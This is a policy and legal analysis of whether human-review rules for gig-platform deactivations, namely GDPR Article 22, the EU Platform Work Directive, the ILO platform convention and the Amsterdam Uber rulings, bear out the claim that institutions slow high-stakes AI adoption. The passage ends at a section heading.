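# Whether human review rules in gig work show that institutions slow high-stakes AI

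## The claim that institutions slow high-stakes AI, and how gig work could test it

Gig platforms are companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash that hand out short jobs, mostly rides and deliveries, through a phone app. Their software does much of what a supervisor would do elsewhere, including offering jobs, setting pay, tracking performance and, in some cases, shutting workers out. Several legal systems now require a human to make or review the decision to shut a worker out. These rules are relevant to a wider dispute about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will spread through work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

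Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, England, in November 2019. The app asked him for photographs of his face, which recognition software checked. In 2021, after a failed check and a further automated process, Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" in the pictures. It later let him back without fully explaining how that happened, according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the British regulator that helped fund his legal claim. Manjang told the campaign group Privacy International that he had only wanted a human to look at his images. *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, by BBC News, quotes Uber as saying that its identity check already includes "robust human review". The two sides settled out of court.

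If a legal duty to involve a human slows the automation of decisions like this one, gig work supports the broader claim that institutions keep AI from spreading quickly where the stakes are high. If it doesn't, gig work is evidence against that claim from a field where millions of people work.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the broader claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that AI may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can and should keep control of it.

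They separate four stages that are easy to confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the social process through which use spreads. Each stage has its own speed limits, so methods can advance quickly without use growing as quickly. Their historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned whole plants around the production line.

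They argue that safety further limits the use of AI in high-stakes work. Their main evidence is a list, from earlier research, of about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then make decisions about them. Typical applications predict criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most use regression and other decades-old statistics, and none uses modern methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution makes sense. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the disease.

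Narayanan and Kapoor infer from such cases that there are "extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks". They write that regulation often enforces these limits, citing the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act. They predict that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks".

Law has a less definite role in this argument than the phrase "speed limits" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their evidence as consistent with their view and ask for more empirical work on the causes of the lag. They also say they have seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks even where regulation is absent. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they name regulation as a cause of the lag alongside the need to build products and to change how organisations work. They keep their argument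 about misuse separate, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument therefore contains two claims, that consequential automation spreads slowly and that law is one of the reasons. Evidence from gig work could contradict the first and still support the second, for instance if platforms automated quickly where no rule restricted them and slowly where one did.

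The 50 applications spread, but sophisticated methods lagged behind. A rule that blocks every driver whose average rating drops below some threshold needs no machine learning, and a platform could remove thousands of people with it without contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI spreads slowly. European data-protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement, however simple or advanced the software. Gig work is therefore a good test of the claim as it applies to automated decisions, but only a partial test of the claim about AI. The face recognition that locked Manjang out does count as AI.

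### Human control without a human in every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI, but they are critical of the "human in the loop" control that platform law mostly relies on, in which someone must approve every decision the system makes. They argue that this gives up most of the benefit of automation, so in most settings either the human approves decisions without scrutiny or a less safe rival wins the market. They prefer audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, fail-safes, and designs that make actions easy to reverse. They also criticise laws that only distinguish fully automated decisions from all others. Under such a law, a company with careful monitoring may carry the same burden as one with no oversight, and has little reason to develop anything better.

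This makes the gig-work evidence hard to interpret. Suppose platform reviewers approve whatever the software proposes. This report calls that token review, meaning that a human is involved on paper but has no real power to change the outcome or makes no real effort to. Widespread token review would weaken the claim that regulation enforces a limit, but it would also support the essay's own warning about rubber stamps.

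The essay does not discuss platform work. It mentions Uber only as the owner of a self-driving unit with a "notoriously lax safety culture", and its one passage about drivers, taken from the scholar Karen Levy, is about how much of a trucker's job resists automation. Narayanan and Kapoor do list worsening labour conditions among the systemic risks of AI, so poor treatment of gig workers by an app would fit their view. But gig work is useful as a test partly because they did not choose it as an example.

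### The basic terms

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. Amazon Flex, Amazon's package-delivery app, gives each driver one of four standings, from "Fantastic" down to "At-Risk", and a driver at the bottom may lose their account. Human Rights Watch found in *The Gig Trap* (2025) that it is unclear how the app calculates these standings, but drivers understand that late arrivals and missing packages count against them.

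That loss is deactivation, the temporary or permanent blocking of a worker's platform account. A driver in Nairobi described temporary deactivation in Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*: "It starts with 24 hours, then three days, then longer." A bill before the Illinois General Assembly also treats both suspending a driver and blocking access to the network as deactivation.

A deactivation may or may not be a solely automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, explains that a company may not let an algorithm alone make decisions that significantly affect someone's life.

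Rules can involve a human in two ways, which differ in timing. A human decision rule requires a human to make the decision before it takes effect. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data-protection authority, applied such a rule when the authority fined Uber in August 2026. She said that the automated decisions to deactivate drivers "should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Although she said "reviewed", this is a decision rule because the human must act before the decision takes effect.

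Human review here means that a person re-examines, on request, a decision already in force. A Chicago driver asked for this in early 2026, after Uber had treated her temporary licence as a forgery. Knowles and Green (2026), in *Uber deactivation blunder*, report that she phoned about eight times and filed an electronic appeal, which Uber denied. She lost three months of work. Days after a television station made inquiries, Uber reinstated her, apologised and paid her an estimate of what she would have earned. The driver and Uber give different accounts of the original mistake. She says support staff told her an AI system had flagged the document, while Uber says a human reviewed it and got it wrong.

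A human review mandate is any law that imposes a human decision rule, human review, or both.

### Is deactivation a fair test?

Deactivation seems to be a high-stakes decision because it immediately takes away a worker's income. *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (The Star, 2025) reports that Steve McDougall, a courier in Massachusetts, was earning about $900 a week from Uber Eats and DoorDash before he lost access. Favor, a Texas delivery company, blocked a worker in November 2020 over a delivery she had in fact completed. She sent in photographs and location data and had her account back within a week, but Favor was her only source of income, and she told Human Rights Watch that she fell behind on rent. The decisions on Narayanan and Kapoor's own list have important consequences for people, and deactivation clearly seems to as well.

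Legislators have also targeted the practice directly. Besides the GDPR, the EU has the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. Gig work therefore has rules in force to examine, which arguments about regulation and AI often lack. Some of these rules have been in use for years, and places without them allow a comparison. The workforce is also large. Human Rights Watch cites a European Council estimate of 43 million platform workers in the EU in 2025.

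However, deactivation has weaknesses as a stand-in for the essay's own examples. A wrongly blocked account causes no physical injury, and the platform can restore the account, though not the weeks of lost pay. Platforms also do not need an authority's permission before they start using deactivation software. That requirement, called prior approval, is a much stronger tool than a human review mandate, which applies to single decisions once the system is already running. Even if mandates do not slow automation, the licensing of medical devices might still do so.

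The incentives differ too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason humans stay in control, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That is plausible for a car company whose vehicles crash. But a platform that blocks an honest courier may lose very little if another courier takes the order, and the blocked courier bears the cost. The essay allows for such cases. It attributes races to the bottom on safety to companies that can leave others to bear the harm, and it treats social media as a field where the market fell short and regulators were slow. Deactivation looks closer to social media than to self-driving cars in this respect, although the harm is far easier to trace to its source.

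Electrification was slow because factory owners had to replace an existing way of working. App-based companies had no old way of working to replace, and their numbers grew fast. The International Labour Organization counted 142 labour platforms in 2010 and 777 in 2021, according to figures reproduced by Human Rights Watch. These counts don't directly measure how many companies automated deactivation, but they suggest that one of the usual limits on diffusion was weak in this sector from the start. That makes gig work a hard test of the general prediction that adoption will be slow, but a fairly clean test of the narrower claim that law slows it, since fewer other things could be causing a delay.

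Finally, safety can also be a reason not to delay removals, because a rule that delays mistaken ones can delay justified ones too. Platforms deactivate people for violence, harassment and theft as well as for low ratings, and Uber defends its face check as a protection for everyone who uses the app.

### Four senses of "brake"

The claim that law slows automation can mean that law delays it, ends a practice already in use, adds cost or steps, or corrects errors. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

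| Sense of "brake" | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: platforms automate deactivation later, or extend it more slowly, than they would have without the law | Platforms hold back where a mandate applies and go ahead elsewhere; company records give the law as the reason | Automated deactivation spreads while a mandate is in force, or spreads equally fast with and without one |
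| Ending: a platform gives up a practice already in use | The practice stops after a ruling, a fine or a new statute, and people with real authority take over the decision | The practice carries on, comes back in a form the law does not cover, or had already stopped for commercial reasons |
| Cost or steps: automation becomes slower or dearer to run | The platform employs trained reviewers and waits for them before it blocks an account | Reviewers approve cases in seconds, or the extra time and effort fall on the worker |
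| Correction: wrong decisions do not stand | Reviewers overturn mistaken deactivations promptly and without outside pressure | Reviewers repeat the software's mistakes, or workers cannot reach a reviewer at all |

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends most on "slow" in the sense of delay, because diffusion is about how fast use spreads. Delay is also the hardest sense to establish, because a platform that never automated a decision for fear of the law leaves little evidence that it held back. The best available evidence is therefore a comparison between places, or between the years before and after a rule took effect.

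It is easier to see whether institutions end a practice than whether they delay its spread. Uber has stopped the violations in the Dutch case, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, though it has appealed against the fine. But the incidents ran from 2018 to 2022, so the practice had years to spread. The case can therefore support the claim that institutions end such practices while counting against the claim that they delay them.

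The cost to platforms depends partly on where a rule adds a step. A rule requiring a human decision adds it before the block, so the automated process has to wait. Human review adds it after the block, so the software acts at full speed and the worker waits. The appeal step added in Chicago delayed only the driver. Even a step before the block affects diffusion only if it costs enough to change what platforms choose to automate.

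A platform could leave every deactivation to software and still correct its mistakes well, which would be good for workers without slowing anything. The natural measure of correction is the reversal rate, the share of appealed deactivations that reviewers overturn. A high rate means that reviewers have real power, but also that many of the appealed decisions were wrong. A low rate is equally consistent with accurate software and token review. Raw counts of deactivations are even less useful. In Chicago city records, which Knowles and Green examined, allegedly fraudulent information or documents were the stated reason for just under 20 per cent of ride-hailing deactivations in 2024 and more than 41 per cent in the first months of 2026. The records do not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones, so the rise could reflect more forgery, more false alarms or both.

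## What the legal texts require and whom they cover

A law can slow the automation of deactivation only if it covers the decision and requires the platform to do something it would otherwise not do. Two EU texts matter most here. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated decisions in every sector, and the Platform Work Directive adds rules only for labour platforms. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted a convention that would extend a weaker version of these rules beyond Europe.

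### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the right applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the package that Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) sets out.

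Deactivation easily meets the first condition. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of credit by a website and online recruitment without human intervention. It also mentions profiling people's performance at work, reliability and movements, which make up much of what a delivery app records about a courier.

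The third condition limits Article 22 to serious effects. European guidelines on automated decisions treat the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect, so permanent deactivation should qualify. A suspension of a few hours is less certain to qualify, since the worker keeps the contract and loses perhaps one evening's pay.

The word "solely" in Article 22 causes the most difficulty. In a passage that *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes, the guidelines warn that a company cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement". A platform could not, for example, avoid it by hiring one person to click "confirm" all day. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count. *Evaluating human intervention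 in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An inspector can establish authority from a job description, but diligence is much harder to check because it depends on what the reviewer does with each case.

If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful in principle, and the worker does not have to object first. But a company may still let software decide alone in three situations:

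- the decision is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

These exceptions could matter a great deal to platforms, which deal with their workers through contracts and might argue that they cannot run a large delivery service without removing suspicious accounts automatically. Recital 71 lists fraud monitoring as a purpose for which legislators may authorise automated decisions. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person at least obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Court requires national laws that authorise automated decisions to provide the same minimum safeguards.

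Unless an exception applies, Article 22 requires a human to make the decision, which could delay automation or make it more expensive. Under an exception, platforms can automate the decision and only the requirement for human review remains, which mainly offers a way to correct mistakes. How much Article 22 restricts platforms therefore depends heavily on how widely courts read the exceptions, especially the one for contracts.

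Even when an exception permits an automated decision, the decision may not be based on sensitive data, including biometric data that identify someone, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. This restriction is directly relevant to face checks.

### When a score is already the decision

A platform could try to stay outside Article 22 by placing an employee between the software and the block. *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, makes that harder, although it concerned a loan. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

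SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

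The Court of Justice held that it could, provided the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Scoring on which lenders draw strongly is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

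By the same reasoning, a fraud score that platform staff almost always follow might itself count as the decision, even if an employee gives the final approval. This is the strongest legal argument against token review in either EU text, because it depends on how much staff rely on the software.

However, the Court tied its answer to a three-party arrangement, and a platform that scores its own workers has no separate client. The point about heavy reliance still applies reasonably well to such a platform, but the point about a gap between two companies applies only if the platform buys its fraud or identity checks from another firm. The Court also set no threshold for "strongly". Reliance in almost all cases is enough, but a platform whose staff reject one flag in five could argue that it falls outside the ruling. Settling this would require records of how often staff depart from the score,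 which the platform holds.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), in October 2024. A directive takes effect mainly through the national laws that transpose it. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed people as well as employees, which matters because platforms usually classify couriers and drivers as self-employed. Intermediaries complicate this coverage. Article 11, on human review, also excludes workers who count as "business users" under another EU law.

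Most of these rules apply even when a decision is not based solely on automated processing. Article 2(1)(i) of the Directive defines automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, including decisions about their accounts. If a trained employee studies a fraud score for half an hour and then suspends the courier, the decision probably falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Directive still covers the system that produced the score.

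Under the human decision rule in Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The Directive's recitals define restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. The rule has no exception for contracts or for authorising laws. A worker's consent does not remove the requirement either, since the recitals reject consent as a basis for processing platform workers' data, on the ground that workers often cannot refuse without harming their position. There is also no exception for emergencies, so a ride-hailing platform that receives a report of an assault at three in the morning needs someone on duty who can suspend the driver.

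The Directive is less clear about who this human must be. Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. Those people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. These conditions are demanding, and the protection matters because an employee who keeps overruling the system may annoy the employer. But the conditions apply to the staff who oversee and evaluate the systems. For decisions such as suspending a courier, Article 10(5) requires only "a human being". A court could well hold that this person needs the same qualities, since a powerless human would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the text does not state this requirement.

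Article 11 governs what happens after the decision. Its main requirements are:

- an explanation, spoken or written, of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and a contact person with whom the worker can discuss it;
- written reasons for a suspension or similar decision, no later than the day it takes effect;
- a review if the worker requests one, with a written and properly reasoned reply within two weeks;
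- correction of a decision that infringes the worker's rights, or adequate compensation if correction is impossible.

Article 11 has two drafting weaknesses. Its title is "Human review", but the paragraph on review requires the platform to reconsider the decision without specifying that a person must do so. The recitals describe this as human review, and a court would probably read it that way. The second weakness is that the deadlines start at different times. The platform has two weeks from the worker's request to reply, but two weeks from the adoption of the decision to correct it. On a literal reading, if a worker asks for a review on the tenth day after the decision, a reply on the twenty-fourth day would be on time, even though the deadline for correction passed ten days earlier.

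Other provisions concern whole systems. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, they must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or abandoning it. These evaluations are closer to the audits that Narayanan and Kapoor favour than to a human approving every case. Article 7 bans some practices. For example, a platform may not use these systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or to identify a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. It may still compare a courier's photograph with the one on that courier's file, where data-protection law allows it.

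Data-protection authorities enforce these rules. Article 24 lets them impose fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling, which Article 83(5) of the GDPR sets at €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

### What the Directive adds and what both texts omit

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions that software takes or supports; for the human decision rule, any restriction, suspension or termination |
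| Exceptions | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | None to the human decision rule |
| When a human must act | Before the decision or, under an exception, afterwards on request | Before the decision, with a review afterwards on request |
| Demands on staff | None in the Article; guidelines ask for authority and competence | Competence, training, authority to override and protection from dismissal, for oversight staff |
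| Written reasons for the individual decision | Not in the Article; other GDPR articles require information about the logic involved | Yes, by the day a suspension takes effect |
| Deadline for a reply | One month, extendable, under the GDPR's general rule in Article 12(3) | Two weeks |
| Remedy | Right to contest; compensation under other GDPR articles | Correction, or compensation where correction is impossible |
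| Minimum review time | No | No |
| Reviewer independent of the platform | No | No |
| Prior approval of the system | No | No |
| Published deactivation counts | No | No |

The Directive protects platform workers more strongly. It drops the three exceptions, settles most arguments about the word "solely" and sets firmer deadlines. The last four rows of the table are a more serious problem for the claim that either text slows high-stakes AI.

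Neither text sets a minimum review time, so a platform can decide how long its staff spend on a case. The texts also don't require an outside reviewer. Article 22 expressly makes the company that controls the data responsible for human intervention, and the Directive's oversight staff work for the platform, although member states must also give workers access to impartial dispute resolution. Neither text requires prior approval of a system, but a platform must assess its system's risks, inform workers' representatives before using it and consult them on major changes.

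The lack of published counts makes the other gaps harder to see. Article 17 lists what platforms must report to authorities and workers' representatives, including the number of workers, their average hours and income, and the standard terms of their contracts, but it omits the number of accounts suspended or closed. Chicago's records, though flawed, do count deactivations. Under the Directive, authorities can request details of how the systems work and obtain the two-yearly evaluation, but researchers could not tell whether suspensions fell after the Directive took effect from the figures it obliges platforms to publish.

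### A courier suspended after a fraud flag

Suppose a self-employed courier who is not a business user works in an EU country that has transposed the Directive. The courier makes three deliveries, but a faulty phone records each one 400 metres from the customer's door, and the software flags the account for probable fraud.

In one version of the case, the software suspends the account by itself. Because no human took part in the decision and the courier has lost a source of income indefinitely, Article 22 makes the suspension unlawful unless an exception applies. If a court accepts that automatic suspension was necessary for the contract, the suspension can stand, and the courier must ask if they want a human to review it. Under the Directive, the platform has broken the rule because no human made the decision, and it would have broken the rule even if the fraud had been real.

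Now suppose an employee sees the flag in a queue and confirms it after eight seconds. Under Article 22, the platform will argue that the decision was not solely automated. The guidelines support the opposite conclusion if the employee confirms flags routinely, and the SCHUFA ruling offers a second argument if staff follow the score in almost every case. For both arguments, the courier needs evidence about the platform's internal practice and does not have it. Under the Directive, the courts would have to decide whether the employee who confirmed the flag took the decision in the sense that Article 10(5) requires. The Directive does help the courier with proof, because national courts must be able to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence.

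An employee who opened the delivery photographs, checked the restaurant's records and called the courier would probably have spotted the fault. Such a review would satisfy both texts, but neither requires any of these steps.

A suspended courier faces much the same wait whether the software acted alone or an employee confirmed the flag in eight seconds. Written reasons must arrive by Friday evening. If the courier requests a review on Monday, the platform has two weeks to reply, and neither text requires it to lift the suspension in the meantime. Steve McDougall, the Massachusetts courier, used to earn roughly $900 a week, so at that rate a two-week wait costs about $1,800. The courier may be able to claim the money back later but will have to pay rent before then.

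### The ILO convention

The International Labour Conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (No. 193) on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. Governments, employers and workers all vote at the conference, which adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Bot Populi, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and fourteen governments abstained, including those of Canada, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and Australia, which has its own deactivation rules.

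*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) reproduces and analyses the convention's provisions on automated systems. Article 13 obliges platforms to tell workers, before they start, about systems that monitor or evaluate their work or generate decisions about it. Article 14 requires states to ensure the "responsible use" of such systems. Article 17 requires states to prohibit the deactivation of workers on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

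Article 15 applies when an automated system has generated a decision. Workers must be able to obtain, on request and without unreasonable delay, a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. For suspension, deactivation, termination and unpaid money, they must also have access to a review "as appropriate". States must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in both explanations and reviews.

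The convention is much weaker than the Directive. It gives workers a right to review on request but does not require a human to make the decision. It sets no deadline in days or weeks. The word "appropriate" appears twice in the provisions on review and human involvement, and states may also take the worker's employment status into account.

De Stefano nevertheless argues that the review must be a meaningful human one. On this view, software that repeats its own assessment with the same data and logic is not conducting a review, and the human reviewer must be able to hear the worker's explanation and reverse the outcome. This reading is sensible, but De Stefano is an advocate as well as a scholar, and discloses having assisted the workers' side during the negotiations and drafted a model convention for the International Trade Union Confederation. The negotiating record will not easily settle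 the point, because the spokespersons for employers and workers agreed Article 15 in private. A government that wanted to do less could cite the word "appropriate" to justify it.

The question has little practical effect for now, because an ILO convention binds only states that ratify it, and there is no sign yet that any state has. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) shows no date of entry into force. BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions, reported in *Mauritius* that Mauritian trade unions were still pressing their government to ratify in September 2026. The convention cannot explain anything platforms have done so far. If states ratify it, its rules on review could correct mistakes but would not delay the software's decisions.

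### What wording alone can prove

Legal wording is good evidence of what a platform may not do. An EU platform that lets software suspend couriers with no human involved breaks Article 10(5) as transposed, and no contract term can make this lawful. A platform that complies cannot automate the final step, but it may automate every step before it, including monitoring the courier, detecting the supposed fraud and recommending a suspension.

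A rule's wording can also help rule out some explanations. If automated deactivation turned out to be rare in a country whose only rule was a right to human review, that rule probably wouldn't be the cause, because it doesn't require review before deactivation.

The legal texts don't determine how much the human decision rule costs a platform. If a platform's software proposes 10,000 suspensions a month and an employee spends ten seconds on each, the reviews take about 28 hours, which one person could do in a week. At twenty minutes each, they take more than 3,300 hours, or the full-time work of around twenty people. The ten-second review gives the platform little reason to propose fewer suspensions, while the longer one does give it a reason. Yet with either, the platform can claim that a human took every decision, unless a court interprets the rule as requiring a minimum level of scrutiny.

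## Court rulings on automated deactivation

Amsterdam courts have twice considered Uber's claim that people, rather than software, decide which drivers to deactivate for fraud. A court accepted the claim in 2021, but an appeal court rejected it in 2023 for three of the four drivers in the case. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, backed them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a linked organisation that helps workers get the data platforms hold about them.

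### The order to reinstate six drivers

Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that, in a separate case, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to restore the accounts of five British drivers and one Dutch driver within a week. The court also awarded them just under €99,000 in total and set a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reproduces the passage in which the court annulled the deactivations and classed them as decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling".

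One of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla, lost his account after the app detected two sign-in attempts from different locations. Uber accused him of sharing the account. A month later Transport for London, which licenses the city's private hire drivers, revoked his licence, so he could not drive for rival apps either. In April 2021 London magistrates ordered the regulator to restore the licence. They found that "no investigation has taken place" and criticised the regulator's willingness to accept Uber's evidence. Transport for London replied that it always asks for the evidence behind a dismissal and reviews it.

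The Amsterdam court ruled against Uber by default, without weighing evidence about what Uber's staff did, so the order is a less clear defeat for automated deactivation than it looks. Uber did not appear in court on 24 February 2021, and according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), the court accepted the union's claim because Uber had failed to contest it.

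The two sides disagreed about why Uber was absent. Uber said it first heard of the judgment on 8 April, six days before the ruling became public. TaxiPoint's *Uber respond to ADCU Dutch court ruling* (2021) reports Uber's argument that the drivers' side should have delivered the judgment to a board member in person. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told Computer Weekly that bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at Uber's headquarters, and that he had warned the company before suing.

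Uber said it would ask the court to set the judgment aside. It is unclear how that application ended or whether the six drivers ever got their accounts back. According to the ADCU union's statement, *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*, Uber had neither reinstated nor paid them when the ruling became public. The case therefore shows that a court can annul automated deactivations and order a platform to reverse them, but it is poor evidence that Uber's human review was a sham or that the order corrected anything in practice.

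### Why Uber won in March 2021

On 11 March 2021 the same court decided three cases that the companies did defend. One concerned four drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of its members had to agree before a driver was deactivated. The court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq, and so found no unlawful automated decision.

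The court did not check whether the two employees worked as Uber described. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that the drivers had not contested Uber's account of its risk team, so the court took it as fact. The three scholars still considered the case "clear-cut" because a whole team made the decisions. Uber said the court had confirmed its "meaningful human involvement".

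Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. Because the court found that humans had made the decisions, it refused the drivers an explanation of the algorithm. It did order Uber to give two of them access to data the company had used against them.

### The appeal and the "symbolic act"

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on human involvement on 4 April 2023. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the process that Uber described. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect several kinds of fraud, and two members of the operational risk team then took the final step. Under Uber's internal protocols, these employees had to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud.

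*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) gives an example from Uber of possible "cancellation fraud", in which a driver repeatedly cancels rides within a short time. A fixed rule can catch that pattern without machine learning.

On paper, Uber's procedure was fairly demanding. It required two people to look beyond the software's flag. The appeal judges wanted to know what those people had contributed to the decisions at issue, and Uber could show them little. Uber told users in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions when it deactivated people it had identified as fraudulent. In messages to three of the drivers, it accused them of fraud without naming any specific conduct. There was no evidence that anyone on the risk team, which worked in Kraków, Poland, had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.

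Uber had also described warning a driver, temporarily blocking the account and then contacting the driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which this had happened. That summary is unreliable on the result, because it also states that every case involved meaningful human intervention. The more detailed legal commentaries agree that the court found no such intervention for three drivers.

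The court found that Uber had failed to explain how its employees in Kraków influenced the outcome, and had not shown their involvement to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It treated the three deactivations as solely automated decisions and found that Uber had breached Article 22. The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest, as the court did not find that the employees had done nothing or that they approved every flag.

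### The driver who lost

The fourth driver's claim failed because Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed. The court considered the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible. The contrast with the other drivers' cases is the best evidence of what the judges looked for.

| | Three drivers who won | Driver who lost |
|---|---|---|
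| Contact before permanent deactivation | No evidence of any | A personal interview |
| Uber's message to the driver | No specific conduct named | Described the conduct behind the decision |
| Finding on the decision | Solely automated, in breach of Article 22 | Real human intervention was plausible |
| Request for information about the automated decision | Uber was wrong to refuse it | Not shown that Uber was wrong to refuse it |

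The court found an interview sufficient, but not a written protocol and a statement that two employees had agreed. Both sides can confirm that an interview took place, and it gives the reviewer information that the software may lack. For instance, if Abdalla had been able to explain the two sign-in attempts to an employee, that person might have reached a different conclusion.

An interview is an imperfect sign of careful review. A platform could train staff to make a five-minute call, read out the accusation and confirm the block whatever the driver says. Another reviewer might spend an hour comparing trip records without calling anyone, but the platform would struggle to prove it unless the reviewer kept notes. In its judgment, the Amsterdam court did not set a minimum review time or ask how often staff rejected the software's flags. The SCHUFA ruling eight months later gives courts a reason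 to examine how heavily staff rely on those flags.

The appeal judgment helps workers most with proof, because the platform holds the records of its reviews. In slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Dutch law professor asks whether the ruling partly reversed the burden of proof. Dutch procedure normally requires the party who makes a claim to prove it, while the GDPR requires a company to demonstrate that it has complied. In Amsterdam, the drivers won largely because Uber's explanation was insufficient. If other courts follow this approach, platforms will have good reason to document their reviews, and perhaps to make them more thorough.

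### A right to an explanation, with a gap

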